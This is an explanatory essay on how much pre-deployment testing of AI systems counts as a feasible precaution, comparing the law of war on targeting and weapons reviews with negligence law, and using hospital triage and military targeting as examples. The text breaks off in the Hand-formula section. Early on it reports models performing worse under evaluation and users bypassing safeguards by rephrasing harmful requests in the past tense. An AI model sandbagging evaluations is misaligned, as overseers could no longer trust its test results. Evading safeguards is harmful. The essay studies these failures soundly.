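# How much pre-deployment testing counts as a feasible precaution for AI deployers

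## Deployers, pre-deployment tests and two kinds of legal duty

Pre-deployment testing covers every check an organisation makes on an artificial intelligence (AI) system before its outputs affect real people. It matters most in high-stakes uses, where an error can kill or injure someone, take away their liberty or cost them a great deal of money. Hospitals use AI to spot patients who are getting worse, and armies use it to suggest targets. Testing takes time and staff and delays any benefit the system offers, so at some point the organisation has to stop testing and start using the system. If the system later hurts someone, a court or an investigator may have to decide whether the testing stopped too soon.

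More testing never removes that question, because a test covers a finite set of cases and the system will meet others. Modern AI makes the gap between tested cases and actual use harder to close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks), describes an experiment with language models that researchers had retrained to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models. In other experiments, models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and users got past safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to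 meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for general-purpose AI.

A narrow tool, such as one that predicts a single illness from blood results, is easier to test than a chatbot because its designers know what inputs it will receive. Testing still covers only a limited number of cases, so a hospital that checks the tool on a few hundred patients can learn very little about an error that affects one patient in ten thousand.

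### Who deploys and who develops

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, whether or not it built the system. A developer builds the system or the model inside it. The European Union's AI Act draws nearly the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers a body that has someone else develop a system and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

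A hospital that commissions a tool from a contractor and runs it under the hospital's name may count as a provider, with a provider's duties. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this as a point that needs careful reading, because the definition of a provider doesn't specify how much control over outsourced work makes a customer a provider. An organisation can clearly be both provider and deployer, as when a hospital's own data team writes a sepsis alert for its wards.

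More often the developer and deployer are separate, and the deployer knows much less. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal evaluations. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting intellectual property or security. The problem is familiar in health care. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), guidance from the body that accredits American hospitals and a coalition for health AI, warns that outside companies often build the tools hospitals use, and that those tools may not go through consistent external review.

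How much a deployer can learn about a tool depends partly on whether the law makes the developer disclose it. Since January 2025, federally certified American health-record software has had to give its users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. In October 2026 the federal health technology office, ONC, ended the requirement, effective 28 December 2026. ONC described the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), as a way to cut burdens on developers and support innovation. Pennic (2026) reported that the whole package was expected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs.

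ONC argued, fairly, that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, but clinicians may have been the wrong readers to count. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the cards served a hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams. Those teams can still get the same facts, but from the end of December they will have to require them in the purchase contract.

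Even when a developer shares its evidence, there may be little of it. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study of all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early December 2025. Researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5 percent had a link to a registered prospective trial. A device can be accurate without such a trial, but a hospital that reads the developer's file will usually find no evidence that the device improved patient outcomes.

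### What a deployer can check, and when

Because the developer's evidence is partial, a careful deployer also gathers its own. The natural order is to start with steps that put nobody at risk and end with those that come after release. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) gives one such sequence for software that helps choose heart drugs: internal validation, validation on data from other places and later times, silent running, early studies with clinicians, a randomised trial, then surveillance. A deployer that buys a finished product starts partway through this sequence.

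A deployer's pre-deployment checks begin with reading the developer's test results, which can show what the developer tested, on which people, and how often the system was wrong in those tests. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask vendors during procurement how they validated the tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients.

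That last request leads to local validation, which means testing the system on the deployer's own cases. The simplest form uses old records whose outcomes the deployer knows. Local validation can show whether the developer's accuracy figures hold for the people the deployer serves. Joint Commission and CHAI give the example of a tool that was developed mainly with data from younger, healthy patients and performs worse on older ones. They call this an obvious case and note that other mismatches are much harder to spot.

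Live data are messier than old records. They can arrive late or with blank fields, and some come from patients the system cannot handle. Silent running, also known as a silent trial or shadow mode, tests a system on live data while hiding its outputs from the people who make decisions. It can show how accurate the system is on current cases, whether it does worse for some groups, and how many alerts it would raise. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) adds that deployers can use the period to choose risk thresholds and check that the system fits into their workflow. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes how radiologists in Britain's National Health Service used silent running to test software that flags abnormal chest X-rays. Nobody treating patients could see the outputs, but the team reviewed them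 afterwards and used the findings to configure the system and write its safety case, the document that argues a system is acceptably safe to use.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that silent running cannot show a deployer whether acting on the system's outputs would help, or whether staff would trust the system too much, because nobody acts on the outputs. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation in health care and wide variation in how researchers describe it. Two hospitals that both report a "silent trial" may therefore have done quite different amounts of work.

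Staged release comes next. The deployer lets the system affect a few people, or one department, before it affects everyone, and it may require a person to approve each output at the start. This step can reveal how staff behave once they see the outputs, and whether people fare better than those the system has not yet reached. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish three ways of running a live system:

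- a person reviews each output before anything happens;
- the system acts and a person checks afterwards;
- the system works alone and passes on the cases that meet set criteria.

They do not treat these as rungs on a ladder. For many uses, they argue, review before action may be the right arrangement permanently.

After release, the deployer needs to monitor the system by measuring its errors in use. Monitoring can reveal that the system has got worse since the tests, because patients changed, a data source changed or the vendor shipped an update. But a successful system can appear to be failing. If software predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a nurse steps in and the patient recovers, the prediction looks wrong in the records, although it may have saved a life. To tell successful systems from failing ones, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons where possible,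 or methods such as introducing the system in different places at different times.

Counting how often people overrule the system has a similar weakness, because the people may be wrong. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, runs a pilot in which AI helps to decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not (Nonalgorithmic relays these numbers from press reports on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing). This is probably strong evidence against the software. But in a study of AI that extracts quality measures from hospital records, which Poursoltan and colleagues cite, nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and human staff came from human error.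 A deployer can use a log of disagreements to choose which cases to check, but someone still has to find out who was right.

The remaining step is to prepare a fallback, a way to stop the system and carry on the work without it. Rehearsing with the system switched off can show whether there are still enough staff with the skills and tools to do the job themselves. Published advice on this is sparse. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* encourages the heads of operating rooms and sterile-supply departments to define fallback and override procedures, but it offers no evidence on which procedures work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found a broader lack of evidence. Many publications say that hospitals need someone responsible for each tool and a plan for retiring it, but there is little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor,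 adapt or retire tools in practice.

### International humanitarian law

None of this specifies how far a deployer should go at each step. Similar questions have long come up in two bodies of law, one of which is the law of war.

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting. It binds states, organised armed groups, and individual commanders and soldiers. Anyone who plans an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible at the time. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, stress that states and commanders cannot pass this duty on to technology. An army that buys an AI decision-support system, which recommends targets for a person to approve, is still responsible for checking those targets.

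Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 IHL treaty, also requires states to review the legality of each new weapon, means or method of warfare before they adopt it. Assaad and Dorsey say this duty arguably binds states outside the treaty too, as customary law. They doubt that a single review is enough for AI. A dataset can hardly capture a battlefield where terrain and civilian presence keep shifting, and models may change after deployment. People also change what they use a system for. Project Maven, an American military programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting.

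The armed force itself is usually the first to judge an attack, through internal investigations and courts martial. Other states' courts may also try individuals, as may the International Criminal Court where it has jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice can hear disputes between states that accept its authority. A state that breaks the rules owes reparation, and a person convicted of a war crime can go to prison. In practice, breaches often have no legal consequences. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court does not list failure to take precautions as a separate crime, so a commander who relied on poorly tested software but never meant to harm civilians is unlikely to stand trial there.

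### Tort law

Tort law is the civilian counterpart. It lets people who have been wronged sue whoever wronged them, usually for money. The most relevant branch is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. The duty to take this care applies to almost everyone, including companies, private individuals and, in many situations, public bodies. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) is mainly about the people who build AI, but it applies the same reasoning to users, who can be at fault for carelessly using a system that someone else trained.

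The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was a real injury. The standard of proof is "more likely than not". In the United States a jury ordinarily decides whether the care was reasonable, while in many other countries a judge does. The remedy is compensation, and American courts can add punitive damages.

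Negligence law requires an injury, so nobody can sue until someone has been hurt. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but cannot be sued for negligence. Likewise, a hospital that switches on an untested system cannot be sued for negligence if nobody is injured. Under IHL, by contrast, an attacker can breach the duty of precaution even if the attack harms no civilian.

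A claimant must also prove causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. A deployer can reply that one more month of testing would not have found the fault, and the claimant then needs evidence of what that testing would have found. There may be several defendants, because responsibility for an AI system is spread across the model developer, the application developer, the deployer and the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as an open question whether existing liability rules can handle this shared responsibility.

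The two laws are worth comparing because both judge precautions that people took under uncertainty while exposing others to danger. A commander and a hospital manager each decide before they know which errors the system will make, and the people affected by those errors had no say in the tests. Each law therefore needs a way to judge how much care was enough, given what the decision-maker could have known.

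### A hospital that buys a triage system

A hypothetical hospital buys an AI system to decide which emergency patients can safely wait, because its emergency department is crowded and short of staff. The hospital is the deployer, and the company that sold the system is the developer. Until now, the hospital's nurses have done this sorting, called triage, using a written scale that ranks urgency based on the patient's complaint and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure.

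The system can rate a patient as more urgent than they are, which wastes scarce beds and delays others, or it can tell a seriously ill patient to wait, which doctors call under-triage. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026) links under-triage to delayed recognition of serious illness and to preventable deaths. Primary care studies give some idea of how often it happens. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, found rates between 2% (9 of 581 cases) and 17.2% (151 of 877). The studies defined under-triage differently, and the one with the lowest rate counted only cases that met a stricter test of harm. None reported a serious adverse event that it attributed to the AI. But these were primary care tools, and primary care patients are on average much less ill than those who arrive by ambulance.

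The hospital has the developer's test results, which come from other hospitals, and its own records of past patients and their outcomes. It could run the software alongside the nurses for some weeks or months without acting on its output, then let it sort only minor complaints, then everyone. Once the software is live, the hospital could track patients who got worse after the software assigned them to wait, and keep enough nurses in practice with the old scale to take over if the software fails. Each step takes money and nursing hours, and each week of delay prolongs the waits the software was meant to shorten.

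## Treaty texts and military practice: what counts as a feasible precaution in war

An armed force that buys software to suggest targets has much the same choices as the hospital with its triage system. It can test for another month, run the software alongside its analysts without acting on the output, or start using it now. Its duties to the people at risk come mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires states to review new weapons. The drafters were thinking of aircraft and artillery, and Article 57 doesn't mention testing. Testing still matters because commanders cannot carry out several of the article's duties unless they know how often their weapons and information are wrong.

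### The duties in Article 57

The article first gives the parties a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. "Operations" is broader than "attacks", so the duty plausibly also covers preparation, including choosing and setting up targeting software. The duty is vague, and lawyers disagree about how much it requires.

The duty to verify targets is more precise. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. If software suggested the target, someone has to check whether the suggestion is right.

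Planners must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians near a genuine target. A system that identifies tanks reliably in open desert may be the wrong means in a town. A separate clause forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That clause doesn't contain the word "feasible", so a commander cannot excuse a disproportionate attack by arguing that a less harmful one wasn't feasible.

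Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. With an AI system, this is possible only if someone monitors the operation and can still stop the weapon. The attacker must also give civilians effective advance warning where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

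### "Practicable or practically possible"

Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". The usual definition, "practicable or practically possible", comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its protocols on mines and on incendiary weapons tie the definition to all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. When states amended the mines protocol in 1996, they added examples of those circumstances:

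- the short- and long-term effect of the mines on local civilians, for as long as the minefield exists;
- possible ways to protect civilians, such as fences, signs, warnings and monitoring;
- the availability and feasibility of alternatives;
- the short- and long-term military need for the minefield.

The list covers mines and similar devices, so it can only illustrate what "feasible" means elsewhere. Its third item, on alternatives, matters most for AI. If analysts could find the same targets with fewer mistakes, though more slowly, an armed force that chooses the software has to justify rejecting that alternative.

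The words "at the time" mean that commanders are not judged in hindsight, but they don't excuse every gap in knowledge. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that if a party chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves less time to verify targets, it cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipped precautions. The same reasoning seems to apply to an army that had a year to test a system, didn't test it, and then says nobody knew about the fault.

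More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I. Non-parties include the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Wolf (2025) writes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify targets is likely customary law, in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The United States accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions, but its Law of War Manual describes the standard as due regard or diligence, not an absolute duty to do everything possible.

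### Two readings of "feasible"

How much testing the law requires depends on whether "feasible" allows an armed force to weigh the military burden of a precaution. Wolf thinks it does. Precautions slow operations, use up staff, expose troops to danger and let some real targets escape. States usually cannot use such burdens as an excuse. The ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, for example, has no exception for armies that find it burdensome. But Article 57 requires everything feasible, which is less than everything possible, and the accepted definition of "feasible" mentions both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf takes the humanitarian side to be the number of civilians a measure would spare, and the military side to be the burden it would impose. He concludes that a measure is feasible when the first outweighs the second.

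His last step is the weakest. The definition requires commanders to take both kinds of consideration into account, but it doesn't tell them to compare the two and act on the larger. There is also no agreed rate for trading civilian lives against staff hours or missed targets.

On a stricter reading, the only limit is what is practically possible. Military circumstances can make a measure impossible, as when no drone is free or the target will be gone in ten minutes. But if a commander can take the measure and still carry out the attack, they must take it, even if the benefit to civilians seems too small to justify the military disadvantage. The wording gives this reading some support. Article 57 requires "everything" feasible and "all" feasible precautions, while its clause on excessive harm explicitly weighs harm against advantage, so the drafters knew how to write a balancing test when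 they wanted one. Some delegations had wanted "feasible" to depend partly on whatever was relevant to the success of military operations. In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called this too broad and feared that commanders would use it to neglect their humanitarian duties.

The strict reading works best during an operation, when time and available equipment set the limit. It works less well for testing in the years before a system is used, when very little is impossible. An army can always test for another week, so if the strict reading were taken literally, it would never be allowed to stop testing.

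Both readings require tests that take little time or money and would prevent serious errors. They differ when a test is possible but slow or expensive. Suppose an army could delay a targeting tool by three months to test it on data from the region where it will fight. On Wolf's reading, the army must estimate how many wrongful strikes the delay would prevent and weigh them against what it would lose by waiting. On the strict reading, it must run the test unless it cannot carry out the operation without the tool. US practice is closer to Wolf's reading. The Law of War Manual lets commanders consider the likely humanitarian benefit of a precaution alongside its cost and its effect on the mission.

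### Where a targeting system goes wrong

Discussions of AI in targeting usually focus on the person who approves each strike. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers the earlier stages, because a mistake at any of them can put a civilian on the target list. He divides the targeting process as follows:

| Stage | How a civilian can become a target | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Lawyers wrongly treat a whole class of people as lawful targets | Gather more evidence about the class |
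| Choice of method | The force picks a method that makes more mistakes than another it has | Use the more accurate method |
| Choice of features | The software relies on traits that many civilians share | Measure the error rate, choose better traits or demand a closer match |
| Classification | The software malfunctions, or an operator approves a wrong suggestion | Fix the software; give operators more time, training or information |
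| Identification and location | The force finds the wrong person, or the right person in the wrong place | Demand stronger evidence of identity and location |

Membership of the enemy's armed forces makes someone a lawful target, and a uniform is a reliable sign of membership. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so software has to combine weaker signs. Wolf illustrates this with Lavender, a system that +972 Magazine reported Israel was using in Gaza. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf does not assume that the report is accurate. According to the magazine, Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Press reports mention signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The operator's only check was reportedly to confirm that the person was male.

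Wolf gives an invented example with ten such signs. A person who shows all ten might have a 90% chance of being a genuine target, and a person who shows nine might have a 75% or 80% chance. Someone has to decide how close a match must be. In another of his examples, people who match completely are genuine targets 99% of the time, but only half of all genuine targets match completely. If the force accepts partial matches, it finds more of its enemies but also puts more civilians on the list.

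The first precaution Wolf proposes at this stage is to measure the false-positive rate, which in his examples is the share of people the system nominates who are not lawful targets. If the rate is extremely high and operators don't correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful however hard it would be to do better. If the rate is lower, the force needs to know it to judge which further precautions are feasible. Suppose an improvement would halve the errors but delay the system. Among 1,000 nominations, it would remove 100 errors if 20% of nominations are wrong, but only five if 1% are wrong. The delay is the same in both cases, so the improvement could be feasible in the first and not in the second.

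Even under the reading more favorable to armed forces, a force without an estimate of the error rate cannot show that a precaution it skipped would have saved too few people to justify the burden.

False positives are hard to count, though, because in war it is often unclear who was a fighter. A force could take a random sample of nominations before any strike and have analysts investigate them using other sources, much like a hospital's silent running. The analysts would make mistakes too, so the result would be an estimate. The force would also want to know how many wrong nominations its operators catch and how often its older methods fail. Wolf points out that AI need not have a higher error rate than those methods. If its rate is lower, choosing it may itself be a precaution.

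### The bombing of Mekele

International tribunals have rarely had to decide whether an attacker did everything feasible. One of the few clear rulings concerns an air raid on the Ethiopian city of Mekele on 5 June 1998, during the border war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Eritrean aircraft set out to attack the airport, a lawful target, but cluster bombs fell around the Ayder school. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians dead, including 12 schoolchildren.

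The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up to settle claims from the war, ruled in 2004. Eritrea was not a party to Additional Protocol I, but both sides accepted that Article 57 reflected customary law. The commissioners did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. Eritrea had good reason to use its few aircraft against Ethiopia's air force. Its pilots and the people who programmed the targeting computers had very little experience. The commissioners thought it possible that two aircraft flew with the same wrong target data, or that one pilot aimed at the smoke from another's bombs.

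The commissioners accepted that the law does not require precautions that are practically impossible. They still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, and they faulted it for not taking appropriate steps afterwards to prevent a repetition. Inexperience could explain the error but did not excuse it. This is probably the most important point in the ruling for a force adopting unfamiliar technology, since nearly everyone who uses a new AI system is inexperienced with it. The award does not specify how much checking would have been enough or which tests were needed, although comparing the loaded coordinates with the airport's known position would presumably have taken minutes.

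### NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia

The other main text is a 2000 report by a committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. The committee applied a more lenient test and recommended no investigation. It was looking for crimes by individuals, whereas the Claims Commission was deciding what a state owed.

The committee described the duty to do everything feasible as high but not absolute. Commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify those targets. The committee reasoned that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they have worked adequately in a very high percentage of cases. NATO had released 23,614 air munitions, and the committee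 put the number of civilian deaths at about 500.

This reasoning has a gap, because a high success rate doesn't show that the remaining errors were unavoidable. Even if a deployer's system is 99% accurate, a simple check might have caught most of its errors. The committee also had no measured error rate. It worked largely from public documents, and when the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms.

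For part of the war, NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, a height at which crews might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in this and thought modern technology had compensated for the limited view in the vast majority of cases. So the safety of aircrews counted, as it would on Wolf's reading. On 14 April 1999, pilots near Djakovica attacked a convoy that included refugees, killing around 70 people. The committee thought the crews could have benefited from an earlier look from lower down, but it did not find the recklessness that criminal charges would require. It also noted that they suspended the attack once they suspected civilians were present.

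On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office. An intelligence officer had worked out the office's position from a street address, using a method unsuited to precise targeting, and the databases others used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address. The committee held that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face criminal charges for relying on wrong information from another agency.

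Wolf uses the embassy case to show why the duty to verify must cover identification. The targeters had identified the wrong building, but had made no legal error about what kind of building was a lawful target. The case also shows that a second check adds little if it relies on the same faulty records as the first. The same may be true when an analyst reviews an AI nomination by looking at the data that produced it. Outdated target data came under scrutiny again after the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

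### Weapons reviews and software that only advises

Article 57 applies to attacks, while the review duty in Article 36 begins earlier, when a state starts to study a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewers must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews.

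The review is a legal exercise, so reviewers need not ask whether a system is efficient or worth its price. They consider its normal expected use rather than every possible misuse, but they need test results. Buchan imagines an armed, self-driving vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it with conditions for commanders to follow. Buchan also warns that if nobody can explain why a system performs well, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Where developers cannot show that a system is predictable and secure, reviewers may restrict it to defensive tasks or stable environments, require direct human control, or reject it.

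A state that buys a system must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the vendor's assurances or another state's approval. Vendors may overstate accuracy, and the buyer may combine the system with weapons or tactics the vendor never considered. Hospitals have similar reasons to validate systems locally.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to an AI decision-support system, since it doesn't fire anything itself. Article 36 doesn't define "means of warfare". Buchan adopts a common definition, under which the term covers equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. By that definition, software that helps find targets needs a review even if a person makes the final decision, but software for mapping terrain or navigating does not. The United States reviews a narrower category, weapons and weapon systems. It does so as a matter of policy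 and does not regard Article 36 as customary international law. Under that approach, a targeting sensor built into a missile needs a review, but a separate program that shows officers where to send the missile might not.

Buchan's position is stronger if the review is meant to catch unlawful effects before they happen, because a wrong recommendation can kill a civilian as easily as a faulty sensor can. But his definition comes from legal commentary, and a state outside the treaty can decline to follow it. Buchan is more doubtful than Assaad and Dorsey that Article 36 binds such a state as customary law, since so few states carry out reviews. He relies instead on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for IHL, which he thinks requires some review before a system reaches the battlefield.

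Buchan thinks a material change to a system requires a new review. A state would need to review cyber-defence software again if it modified the software to attack enemy networks, but it would not need to review a drone again after making it lighter to save fuel. Buchan rejects the idea that review should continue throughout a system's life, which Australia has adopted for autonomous weapons.

### Reviewing again after a failure

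Some faults come to light without any change to the system. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, describes two invented cases. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians over a month because the software misreads a pattern on local clothing when seen from a particular angle. The force had tested the drones on regional dress but had not found this fault. In the other, officers under pressure word their questions urgently when using a language model to help analyse targets. The model's answers then favour speed over accuracy, and the officers approve many civilian targets before an outside organisation's report exposes the problem.

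A rule that requires a new review after a modification would not apply to either case, because the software had not changed, only people's knowledge of it. Kwik therefore proposes that reviewers treat every approval as provisional, keep collecting data after adoption without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when the data justify it. Withdrawing approval would be a reasonable response for the language model, while it might be enough to ban the drones from regions where people commonly wear such patterns.

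A formal review would probably take longer than the month in which these people died, so Kwik adds a faster process in the field. Units would track harm to civilians after each use and report it to neighbouring units as well as to their superiors. A platoon that sees one mistaken killing may put it down to bad luck, but a commander with reports from several platoons can see a pattern and ground the drones before anyone has identified the cause. However, Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found American assessments after strikes were often slow and incomplete, and focused mostly on whether the strike had achieved its military purpose. A force that collects so little information about civilian harm would struggle to follow Kwik's proposal or to measure the error rate that Wolf wants.

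Kwik presents this as best practice rather than binding law. Article 36 refers to study, development, acquisition and adoption, and a duty that continues after adoption is hard to derive from those words. Continuous monitoring would also burden states with few resources. But an armed force can have a duty to act on a fault it knows about even if it has no duty to repeat its formal review. The Mekele ruling suggests that a failure to correct an error can count against a state under Article 57.

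The strongest disagreement is over what a force must know before first use. Kwik would accept a reasonable belief, based on the information available, that the system complies with the law. Human Rights Watch insists that attackers must be able to foresee the system's performance with sufficient confidence, and that an attack with a system whose effects they cannot anticipate is unlawful even if no civilian is hurt. It welcomes responsible iteration, but not battlefield use as a substitute for learning beforehand how a system behaves. Kwik would agree with much of that, since Kwik's proposal addresses the faults that remain after a force has met its existing duties to test and review.

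### What governments have committed to

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023, is the most detailed of the policy texts. It requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. As Kwik notes, an approved system needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A change of battlefield can therefore require a new review even if the code is unchanged. But the directive covers weapons, so a stand-alone program that only recommends targets can fall outside it.

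American policy has since put more weight on speed. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, the defence secretary told the department to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board can't waive the law of war, but it could waive much of the testing that officers would rely on to show they had complied with it.

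The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for appropriate and rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life cycle. The declaration is not binding and leaves each state to decide how much testing is appropriate. Human Rights Watch objects that abstract language about "responsibility" in such documents risks obscuring duties that states already have. It wants a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place, and a process for developing common testing practices.

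States came closer to specific rules in talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW. An expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would have required states to review such weapons before adopting them, and again after changes with a significant impact on how they select and engage targets. It also called for testing and evaluation so that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do in its expected use. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked the negotiators to delete the word "significant", which it thought too permissive, and cautioned against testing based on "realistic simulations".

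The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards.

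The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last night the text lost the word "protocol", then the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and finally the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept. On 21 November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The conference therefore produced no binding rule on testing, and because the CCW works by consensus, either country can block one there in future.

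## Court rulings: what reasonable care demands before a technology is used

Civil courts have far more experience than war tribunals in deciding whether someone took enough care. For well over a century, people hurt by machines, drugs and medical treatment have sued, and courts have had to explain what the defendant should have done beforehand. Few of these rulings concern AI, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the duty of reasonable care already binds the companies that build advanced AI, without any new statute.

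### What a claimant has to prove

If a hospital's triage software tells a patient with chest pain to wait, and the patient has a heart attack in the waiting room, the patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damage to win a negligence claim.

A hospital's duty of care to its patients is usually easy to prove. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, stresses that a deployer's duty comes from its relationship with the victim, and that using AI does not raise the standard of care. A hospital therefore owes a patient the same duty whether software or a nurse wrongly tells them to wait. Other deployers may owe no such duty. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, lists hiring, lending and policing among the uses of AI that tort law doesn't regulate. Courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so someone who loses only money because of faulty software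 may have no claim.

Courts decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care by asking what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in similar circumstances. Careful doctors still lose patients and carefully chosen systems still make mistakes, so one wrong output doesn't prove a breach. The patient has to identify something the hospital should have done and didn't, such as checking the software on its own records.

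To prove causation, the patient must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the heart attack or made it less harmful. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. Herbosch thinks AI raises no new difficulty here, because patients in ordinary malpractice cases already struggle to show that better treatment would have changed the outcome.

Damage is rarely in dispute after a heart attack, so the case would probably turn on breach and causation.

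### Judge Hand's formula

The best-known statement of how much care is enough comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor, and the barges broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Boats nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The barge sank with its cargo of US government flour.

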